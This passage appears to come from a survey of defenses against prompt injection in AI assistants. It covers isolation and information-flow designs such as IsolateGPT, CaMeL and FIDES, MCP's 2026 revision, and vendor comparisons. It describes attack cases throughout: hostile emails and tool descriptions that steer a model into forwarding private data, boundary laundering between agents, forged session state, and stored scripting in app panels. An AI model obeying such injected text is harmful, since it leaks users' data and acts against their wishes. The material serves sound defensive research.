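*SECGPT* (2024), a poster by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, shows the benefit of separation with two ride-hailing apps. Quick Ride's description contained an instruction to add $10 to any fare from its competitor, Metro Hail. In an ordinary shared context, Metro Hail's $51.80 fare became $61.80, and the assistant booked Quick Ride for $57. With the apps in separate spokes, it booked Metro Hail for $51.80.

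In another test, which had no attacker, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight through a travel app. The shared version passed the information about the surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When the user refused, the travel app didn't receive the user's name or email address either, so the user had to type them again.

In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on GPT-4, most of them from the InjecAgent benchmark. In the shared version, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed anyway. Because the test contained only attacks, it does not show how often the hub would also warn about harmless requests.

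Both versions completed the same share of ordinary tasks, including 95% of those in which apps had to work together. The cost was time:

| Kind of request | Requests | Shared context | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

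Wu and colleagues stress that the delay was under 30% for three quarters of the requests, but 42 of the 103 requests used no app. Requests that involved several apps took roughly twice as long. The times also exclude the time a user would spend reading permission requests, because the researchers granted every permission automatically. On a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. The times in seconds are dated, since newer models are faster and cheaper. Keeping spokes open between requests would also save some time.

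IsolateGPT is not designed to stop an attack that stays within one app, the way the GitHub leak of 2025 stayed within one server. The hub's planning model also reads the apps' descriptions when choosing which app to use. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted those descriptions, and tool poisoning exploits that assumption.

### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

A second group of designs separates instructions from data instead of separating apps from one another. Many build on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads the emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools that could do harm.

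CaMeL applies the pattern by having the privileged model write a short program before any tool has returned anything. An interpreter runs the program, sends untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program requires it, and records where each value came from. A hostile email can change a value or affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a call that the program doesn't contain.

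The interpreter can also check each call against a policy, such as one that allows private data to be sent only to people who can already read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can permit or forbid email but has no rule about where a message's contents came from. CaMeL is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy because the permission stays attached to the data.

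*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's version, FIDES. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary assistant, while the host attaches two labels to every piece of data: an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the host combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

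### One request through an information-flow system

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary through a chat tool to Dana, the user's manager. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address. (Costa and colleagues discuss a similar request.) The table shows what happens if the host labels everything but still puts it all in one context, and blocks any consequential call from an untrusted context.

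| Step | Event | Integrity | Who may read it | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request enters the context | Trusted | Anyone | Accepted |
| 2 | The model calls the mail tool to read three emails | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed |
| 3 | The emails enter the context | Untrusted | The user | The whole context becomes untrusted |
| 4 | The model obeys the stranger and calls the mail tool to forward the private message | Untrusted | The user | Blocked |
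| 5 | The model calls the chat tool to send Dana the summary | Untrusted | The user | Blocked |

The host would block the call in step 4 whatever the stranger had written, because the model had read untrusted text before making it. The host therefore does not have to recognise the attack. But the same rule also blocks step 5, which the user asked for.

FIDES gets around this by keeping the emails away from the planning model. The first two steps are the same, and then:

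- In step 3 the host stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted.
- In step 4 the planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, for a summary. The host stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
- In step 5 the planning model calls the chat tool, with Dana as the recipient and the second variable as the text. The choice of tool and recipient came from trusted text, so the host allows the call and inserts the summary.

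The stranger's instruction reaches only the model without tools. It can still spoil the summary, for instance by getting that model to return nothing.

Under the confidentiality label, only the user may read all three emails, so a strict rule would stop the host from sending Dana the summary the user requested. The host could treat the request as permission, but someone has to decide for each tool whether it should.

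Some requests also depend on what the emails contain, such as "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. The meeting details go to the calendar in a variable.

The labels don't cover everything a series of calls can reveal. Costa and colleagues accept that someone who can observe which tools the assistant uses may infer something about the hidden data, much as ZombieAgent leaked a name through the order of its requests.

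### What these guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They counted 152 successful attacks with GPT-4o and no protection, and none with FIDES and its policies switched on.

That zero means no attack violated the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers dismissed them after checking by hand. They give three reasons for such corrections across all the designs they tested. In some cases the benchmark counted a call that the host had blocked, which is a scoring error. In others the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link, or the attack changed some text without redirecting the plan. Users might still object to the last two kinds of attack.

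The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last row is the plain average of the four environments.

| Environment | No protection | Policies with one labelled context | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

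Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with the same policies. Compared with an unprotected assistant, however, it completes 34 fewer tasks in every 100. Many of those losses are intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which a host that relies on labels cannot distinguish from an injection. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With FIDES, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, while GPT-4o completed 41%.

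CaMeL's losses look smaller, but the two designs' results rest on different policies and perhaps different models, so they don't show that CaMeL is better. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees, against 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, in a test with GPT-4o, CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

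Security gains don't always carry over to other settings. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that work through a command shell. Across 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models, it found no measurable drop in successful attacks, though it limits this result to its own adaptation of CaMeL. The control probably failed to help because a shell is one tool that can do almost anything, so a plan that allows the shell may already allow the attack.

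Both designs trust the tools' descriptions, which is the more serious gap for a marketplace of third-party tools. CaMeL's privileged model reads the descriptions before it writes the program, and Costa and colleagues assume an attacker cannot change them. The description that redirected email in Invariant Labs' experiment would reach the planning model in either design, and only a separate rule about recipients would stop the resulting call.

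### When protected agents pass text to one another

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents remain safe together if CaMeL protects each of them. They built three agents with GPT-5.2: one that read a database, one that sent messages, and a coordinator that directed the other two. The user asked them to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

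The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden instruction as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its order to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole order as a request from its user, and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses the boundary.

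The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps the labels attached to the data as it moves. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest of the five models tested.

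This matters for IsolateGPT too, because its spokes may send each other free text, which the receiving spoke's model reads. Wu and colleagues rely on the user to screen that text, helped by warnings from the hub.

### Checks added to the protocol

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP. They also try to measure how much MCP itself adds to the security risk, which few others have attempted.

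They describe three weaknesses in the protocol. A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server that uses sampling can write a prompt in the user's role. The specification sets no boundary between servers whose text shares a context. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the launch specification required the user to approve each sampling request, and a host that passed such requests straight to the model was violating it.

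Under AttestMCP, a server needs a certificate, signed by an assistant vendor or similar body, that states what the server may do. The server signs every message and includes a timestamp and one-time number, which stop anyone from resending an old message. Sampling requests carry the server's name. Data may pass from one server to another only if the user agrees. The checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the host has stored the certificate. This is negligible next to the half-second or more that a model takes to answer, but it excludes the time the user spends responding to permission prompts.

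Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137. They used five servers, one of them hostile, and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they gave the models the same functions and hostile text without MCP. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
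|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in data that a server supplies | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

Maloyan and Namiot's experiment doesn't establish that MCP doubled the success of attacks, so it doesn't give competitors good reason to regret adopting it. Given exactly the same text, a model would be equally likely to follow an attacker's instructions with or without MCP, so something in the text must have differed, such as the labels around each result or the number of tools listed. Maloyan and Namiot say they kept the prompting constant, but they don't identify what changed. They attribute the largest increase to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers, but functions that a host calls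 directly and puts in one context have no boundaries between them either.

The abstract gives the increase as 23–41%, but the increases in the table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The overall figure without MCP is the plain average of the rows above it, but the overall figure with MCP is not, with or without the sampling row. The results, which have no margins of error, are fair evidence that these MCP set-ups were easy to attack but weak evidence that the protocol was the cause.

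Another result fits the earlier experiments on shared contexts better. With one hostile server, attacks succeeded more often as the total number of servers rose, from 47.8% of the time when it was the only server to 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

Maloyan and Namiot also measured what separation costs. They compared three rules for data that passes between servers:

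| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Compared with having no restriction, asking the user stops about 30 more attacks per 100 and loses 6.8 tasks per 100. Strict separation reduces successful attacks further, from 31.7 to 8.7 per 100, but also reduces completed tasks from 87.4 to 61.8 per 100.

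Whether the stricter rule is worth it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 in every million tasks involve an attack. Strict separation would stop 230 more of those attacks but lose about 256,000 more tasks, roughly 1,100 for each extra attack stopped. Few people would accept that loss when planning a holiday, though a bank might accept it for payments.

These figures also cast doubt on AttestMCP's own results. By default, AttestMCP asks the user, and attacks succeed 31.7% of the time under that rule in this table. But the earlier table lists 8.7% for attacks between servers, the same as for strict separation. Either the researchers tested the strict setting, which blocks a third of all tasks, or the two tables measure different things. In either case, it would be misleading to quote the 8.7% together with the 87.4% of tasks completed. If the earlier table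 used 31.7% for attacks between servers, AttestMCP's unweighted average would be about 19%.

It is also unclear why AttestMCP helped so much against hostile text in ordinary data. A signature proves which server sent a message but does not show that its contents are harmless, and the publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed every stolen email. Much of the gain may come from the assumption that users read each prompt carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that approval fatigue could weaken this protection, and they did not test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%, with almost no overhead.

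### Can separate contexts give a guarantee?

Wang, Jha and Lin think that even an ideal version of separate contexts would not be enough. In their model, each app has its own context, which starts with a summary of what the app needs from the main conversation. Anything the app writes stays in that context. When the app finishes, the platform inspects its result before adding it to the main conversation.

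That inspection is the weak point. A phone's operating system can check whether one app may send data to another without understanding the message. An app in an assistant returns ordinary language, and "the user prefers Osaka" could be a fact or a manipulation. Telling which requires understanding the sentence, so the inspector has to be a language model, and the sentence can influence that model too. Wang, Jha and Lin conclude that the inspector can lower the risk of an attack but cannot rule one out.

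They support this with research on models' limits. One paper proves, under certain assumptions, that some prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has a non-zero chance of showing. Another found that no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple", although a few lines of ordinary code could enforce that ban.

The argument applies to any design in which a model must read free text and then act with the user's authority. But a host can avoid such a design in two ways.

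A system can restrict what passes between contexts to typed values, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. Ordinary code can check that a date is valid, and a valid date cannot contain an instruction. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from 16 cities carries four bits. But the code cannot check whether a value is correct. A hostile app allowed to supply the destination could still send a traveller to Osaka instead of Tokyo, because Osaka is also a valid city. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could check web addresses automatically, but the leaks from ChatGPT and Copilot showed that an address can carry stolen text.

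Alternatively, the host can keep the text away from any model with authority. In the request about Dana, the host allowed the last call because of its labels. No model had to judge whether the summary was honest, so Wang, Jha and Lin's inspector is unnecessary there. This gives a firm guarantee about which calls untrusted text can cause, provided the labels are right and the host's code has no bugs.

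The share of an assistant's work that fits within these limits varies by type of task. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks as ones where the choice of calls depends on what the tools return. Typed answers might help with these tasks, but they tested a version of FIDES without typed answers, so the benefit is unmeasured. Wang, Jha and Lin are therefore right about an assistant that must do anything its user asks, but too pessimistic about one that can refuse requests that don't fit or ask the user about them.

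### Resistance in the model itself

Most assistants still rely heavily on the model's training to resist attacks, a defence that causes few failures on ordinary tasks. Recent results are better than those of 2023, but they vary widely with the test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attack from a selection of existing test cases worked against a recent model, even without extra defences, but 17.5% of attacks worked on newly generated cases.

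The same study compared several defences on the new cases. CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks but completed only 27.5% of the tasks, far below its 77% on AgentDojo. PromptArmor, a filter that finds and removes injected instructions, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. The percentages on the new cases are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance. CaMeL would also have completed 11 tasks and PromptArmor 36, which is very unlikely to be chance.

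Labelling untrusted text for the model gives mixed results. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) reports 3,510 trials with hostile instructions written in the normal vocabulary of fields such as law and finance. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, halved the success of attacks on Claude Haiku but did nothing for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Having a model paraphrase the text first worked better, reducing attack success by 55–84% depending on the model. Showing the model which app wrote each message could therefore help on one assistant and do nothing on another.

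A fixed set of attacks is also easier to resist than a person who keeps trying. ChatGPT refused Radware's first versions of ShadowLeak, so a test that stopped there would have recorded a success for the defence. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise the text after each failure. To interpret a vendor's published success rate for a new model, readers need to know how many tries each attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from earlier ones.

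Even a very low attack success rate does not amount to a security boundary. At a rate of 2.5%, an attacker who emailed 1,000 users once each would expect to succeed against 25 of them. The rate is also an average over the attacks tested, while a real attacker can choose the one that works. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the average to 0.2%, but the database attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues designed for that set-up still succeeded. They could then trace it to a specific flaw in how the agents passed text, and fix it with a separate channel. If a model obeys a malicious instruction with new wording, more training may make it less likely to obey similar ones, but there is no single flaw to fix.

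A boundary covers only the actions that somebody wrote a rule for. In the request about Dana, the host can guarantee that the stranger's email won't cause the private message to leave the mailbox, but not that Dana gets an accurate summary, because that still depends on how well the model reading the emails resists the stranger's instruction.

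## July to December 2026: the revised protocol and how the assistants now differ

On 28 July 2026 the MCP project released the largest revision of its protocol since 2024. Most of the changes make it easier for companies to run an MCP server on many machines at once. Some also close old security gaps, and others leave developers with work that the protocol used to do for them. *The New MCP Specification*, which Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri wrote a month earlier, before the text was final, warned of five new kinds of attack. All three work for Akamai, which sells network security. In late November the MCP blog listed no newer revision.

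### Calls without a session

Under the November 2025 rules, an assistant had to exchange setup messages with a remote server before calling a tool. The server could reply with a session identifier, which every later request had to carry. A company running its server on several machines had to route each user to the same machine or let all the machines share their session records. The revised protocol removes both the setup exchange and the identifier (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it.

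An attacker who obtained a session identifier could pose as the user, and Zavodchik and colleagues agree that removing the identifier ends this risk. But servers that need to keep information between calls now rely on handles, such as a shop's basket number, which the model copies into later calls. Unlike the session identifier, which travelled in a part of the message that the model did not see, the handle sits in the model's context alongside every other tool's text. The Model Context Protocol project presented this as an advantage when it announced the release candidate, because the model can pass handles from one tool to another.

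Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that anyone who can read or insert a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. That is true of some servers. The Model Context Protocol's final guidance, which is not binding, describes a handle on a server with a login as "a name, not a capability". The server should check on every call that the logged-in user is allowed to use the handle, so that someone who steals it can't use it from a different account. On a server without a login, the handle is the only protection, and the guidance recommends making it hard to guess and letting it expire.

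Even a careful check fails if the attacker acts through the user's own assistant. Suppose a user has one shopping basket for home and another for the office, and a hostile tool result leads the model to pay for the wrong one. The server receives a request from the right user with that user's own handle, so the request passes the check.

### Questions in the middle of a call

A tool sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish, such as permission to delete files. Servers used to send the question while the call stayed open. Now the server ends the call early and returns its questions, usually with saved state. The client collects the answers and resends the whole call with the answers and any saved state.

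Servers may now ask users questions only while handling a request from the client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended. This stops a compromised server from interrupting users unprompted. But a hostile flight tool can still ask for a password during a flight search, when a question would look natural.

Zavodchik and colleagues worried most about the saved state, because the client holds it and could change it. Körbächer (2026) gives an example in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. A server saves a note that it is at step 1 of deleting three files and needs the user's confirmation. A malicious client returns a note with step 2 and a different file. The server then proceeds as if the user had already agreed and deletes that file.

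The final text requires servers to treat returned state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects permissions, access to data or the server's decisions, servers must also protect it against changes, for instance with a code computed from the state and a secret key. If someone edits the state, the code no longer matches and the server must reject it. Developers still have to choose the method, decide how long the state stays valid, and prevent its reuse where that matters. The example in the release candidate's announcement is unsafe to copy because it encodes the state but shows no protection. It decodes to a step number and a list of three files, which anyone could edit and re-encode.

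These rules protect a server and its other users from a dishonest client. But in most of the attacks on assistants, hostile text or a hostile server misled an honest client. Even perfect protection of state would not have prevented ShadowLeak or the attack on GitHub's server.

The new method of asking questions helps honest servers, but a hostile server can skip the questions. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase said its tools would now be able to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that deletes data. This had been hard to do before because Supabase's server kept no sessions.

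Akamai also warns of two risks to servers. A client can write anything in a request's metadata, including a claim to be an administrator. The metadata isn't signed, so a server that grants access based on it is insecure, and the new revision doesn't change that. An attacker could also start many resource-intensive background jobs and then disconnect. The final text requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but developers have to set limits on memory and computing time themselves.

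### Headers that must match the body

Many companies pass their traffic through a gateway, a machine that can block or redirect requests. Clients must now copy the type of request and the tool's name into HTTP headers, the short labels at the top of a web request, so that gateways don't have to read each request in full. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker could send headers that don't match the body. For example, a request might name a tool for reading calendar events in its header and a tool for deleting them in its body. The gateway would let the request through, and the calendar server would delete the event.

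Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes a request's body to reject the request if its headers do not match the body. An attacker could try to evade this rule by claiming to use an older version of the protocol, which lacked it, so the document recommends that gateways relying on these headers reject older versions. The attack described by Zavodchik and colleagues therefore works only against servers that skip this mandatory check, or behind gateways that trust headers on older requests. They do not mention the rule, although the project had announced it with the release candidate in May.

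Their other concern about headers is better founded. A server's developer can mark some of a tool's inputs for copying into headers, where every machine along the route can read them. The final text recommends against marking passwords or personal data, but it requires clients to copy whatever the developer has marked, so users have to rely on the developer's judgement.

### Tool lists and logins

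A server must now state how long its list of tools stays fresh and whether shared machines may store a copy for several users. This reduces traffic but does little about tool descriptions that change after approval. A client may use the old description for a few minutes longer, then load the new one after a delay the server sets. The revision does not require the host to ask the user to approve the tool again.

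Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order, which would help a host compare a new list with the approved one. The list may still change over time and may depend on the requesting account's permissions. A server can therefore give a directory's reviewer and an ordinary customer different lists without breaking any rule.

The revised protocol has stricter login rules. An assistant may use a different login service for each server, and a hostile service could trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. When a login response names the service that issued it, the client must now compare that name with the one it expected. Login services should include the name but don't have to, so the protection is incomplete until they all do. Clients also must not reuse one service's credentials with another. The Agentic AI Foundation says these rules make it less likely that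 a credential from one "trust context" will work in another.

The revision's final text on remote connections only recommends that servers authenticate their callers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it reports that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1, the login standard on which MCP's rules are based. A better login also can't help when the user has signed in correctly and a stranger's text misleads the model.

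A smaller change lets the formal list of a tool's inputs refer to definitions stored elsewhere. If clients fetched those definitions automatically, a hostile server could make them send requests to addresses inside a company's network, as in the request forgery flaws that Google and JPMorgan fixed. The release candidate forbade clients from fetching outside definitions automatically.

### Interface code and features on the way out

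Under the revision, optional additions to the protocol, called extensions, have a formal process and their own version numbers. The first two extensions in the new framework are MCP Apps and Tasks, which handles long-running jobs. Akamai and Kale both warn that interfaces bring an old web flaw, stored cross-site scripting, into assistants. An attacker uses a tool to save code, perhaps as a comment on a shared document. When another user's app displays the comment, the code runs inside the app's panel.

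The sandbox keeps that code away from the rest of the chat window, but the code can still read the panel's contents or display a fake login form. Zavodchik and colleagues add that it could send what it finds to the attacker's server. That would work only if the app's developer had declared an address through which an outsider could collect the data, as was possible with approved addresses in EchoLeak and AgentFlayer. App developers have to clean stored text before displaying it and keep the list of addresses short. The risk dates from January, when MCP Apps became stable, not from the July revision.

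The release candidate's announcement promised that any action started from an app's interface would go through the same consent path as an ordinary tool call. The final text still only recommends such consent, and an app can leave the tool call to the model, as the attractions app did in ChatGPT.

The project has deprecated sampling, logging, and roots, the feature a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in. All three still work, but new software should not adopt them. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that sampling complicated trust because servers called back into the assistant's own model. Sampling was also the most successful route of attack in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment. That route will close when hosts drop the feature, but the project can remove it from the specification no earlier than 28 July 2027. A server that needs a language model is then supposed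 to use one directly. The user's data would go to a model that the server's operator chose, and the host could no longer inspect the request.

Another deprecated option let a server using sampling ask the host to include context from all connected servers. New servers should no longer ask for this, which matters for keeping servers separate from one another.

### Still no provenance for the model

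Servers should now identify themselves in every result. This does not reliably establish provenance, because a server writes its own name and the rules for tools do not require the client to pass it on to the model. The name also would not identify a stranger whose invitation arrived through the calendar server. The revision still leaves any separation inside the context to the host.

In March, the protocol's maintainers published an assessment of tool annotations, which are hints from a server about whether its tool only reads data, might destroy something or deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. The maintainers accept Willison's argument about dangerous combinations and conclude that risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely mix tools from several servers. They also warn that a dishonest server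 can label a destructive tool as read-only, and they recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

A proposal by GitHub and OpenAI would add hints about trust and sensitive data. A host could then treat a session as tainted once a tool had returned untrusted text, and ask for approval more often after that. These hints resemble the labels in FIDES, but they may come from the server that the host has reason to distrust. The Model Context Protocol working group's agenda still listed the proposal as a draft. It also left open whether tool responses should have annotations at all, although untrusted text usually arrives in those responses.

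*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), published on 22 August, lists five priorities, and none of them is provenance or separation inside the context. The nearest is identity for agents, including ways for one agent to give another narrower permissions, which could limit the damage from a misled model. Another planned feature would let a server reveal its tools gradually as a conversation narrows. The context would hold fewer tool descriptions at first, but more would arrive during the conversation, when the user may be paying less attention to what is connected.

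Adoption will take time as well. Kale writes that the new attack surface is already live because the main SDKs supported the revision on the first day. But software built with the new TypeScript SDK keeps using the older protocol unless its developer opts in, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. So assistants will have to handle both versions for some time.

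### Four assistants, several products each

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are each a family of products. A consumer app comes with the vendor's catalogue of tools and default settings. A business product may give administrators control over the tools, while a developer interface leaves most decisions to whoever writes the program. The table lists these products separately and gives the date of any evidence from before July 2026. "Unknown" means that the vendor documents and studies behind the table do not establish whether the vendor has a given control.

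| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish tools | Consumer app: outside developers, with 856 third-party apps in May 2026 | Claude's apps: outside developers, with over 950 servers in the directory | Consumer app: unknown; only Google's own services in 2023. Developer interface: outside MCP servers (2025) | Consumer app: unknown. Copilot Studio, for businesses: outside MCP servers (2025) |
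| Review before listing | Yes, but without detailed published security criteria (May 2026) | Anthropic lists extensions it has reviewed; tests unknown | Unknown | Windows registry: signed code and security tests planned (2025). Copilot: unknown |
| Several third-party tools in one chat | Yes (May 2026) | Yes, in Claude Desktop (February 2026) | Consumer app: unknown. Developer interface: the developer decides | Unknown |
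| Apps can write to the context | Yes, with follow-up messages (May 2026) | Supports MCP Apps, which allows it; Claude's own limits unknown | Unknown; Google had only signalled interest in MCP Apps (January 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot supports MCP Apps; its limits unknown |
| Actions that need approval | Consumer app: unknown. Workspace Agents: prompts that the builder can switch off (June 2026) | Claude Desktop: every call by default, unless the user chose "Always Allow" (2025) | Consumer app: sensitive actions (2025); full list unknown | Windows: each pairing of client and tool, as planned (2025). Copilot: unknown |
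| What administrators can restrict | Unknown | Business product: which groups receive a connector; power to block others unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Separation between tools | One app cannot call another directly, but its text can redirect the model (May 2026) | None documented; a calendar event could trigger another tool (February 2026) | Google's own tools: separate agents that return text to a central model (2025) | Unknown; Microsoft listed "prompt isolation" as future work (2025) |

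Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the administrator controls for Claude. An administrator can authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, and employees in the right groups find it connected when they first log in. This leaves decisions about tools to people who can investigate them, but an employee may start with several tools in one context without having chosen to combine them. Anthropic is also testing MCP tunnels, which connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network. Claude could then use an internal database and tools that read the public web in the same conversation, unless the company or the host keeps them apart.

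Approval settings are the hardest to compare, because a host that asks about every call may be no safer if its users develop approval fatigue. Hosts could use annotations to ask fewer, better questions, but according to the March assessment, no MCP client showed them in its approval prompts. Restricted modes are a firmer control because they remove abilities instead of asking about them. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on. This mode should block Invariant Labs' attack at the step where the assistant opens a pull request.

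### How far the assistants have converged

The case for convergence is strongest for the protocol itself. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the discussions about annotations, and Google and Microsoft both endorsed the July revision. ChatGPT and Claude have also come to look alike as products. Both have large catalogues of outside tools, let several of those tools act in one conversation, and support a standard that lets apps write to the model. (The catalogue totals count different things, apps in one case and servers in the other, so they do not show which vendor has more tools.)

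Most of the evidence for Google and Microsoft concerns products other than their assistants. In the July announcement, Google Cloud's Anna Berenberg wrote about using the revision in Google's "developer tools", and Microsoft's Tina Schuchman described the revision as foundational to Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents. Neither statement covers the Gemini app or the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot supports MCP Apps, which brings it closer to ChatGPT and Claude, but it is unknown whether it lets tools from several outside companies share a conversation.

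Gemini is the best evidence against a single design. Google began with its own services and used separate agents. These agents did not keep hostile text out, but they delayed an attack until the user's next message, while the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude did not need another message. If Google has since opened the Gemini app to many outside developers, a poisoned tool description might have a different effect there than in ChatGPT.

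Even assistants that follow the same protocol may give their models different text. A tool's result can carry the same output in more than one form, and according to the August roadmap from Model Context Protocol, a server's developer cannot know which form a given client will show the model. A host that keeps the ordinary text of a result would be open to attacks hidden there. ChatGPT apparently removed that text for tools with widgets. The project plans to settle on one rule, which would make tools more reliable but also make attacks easier to carry from one assistant to the next.
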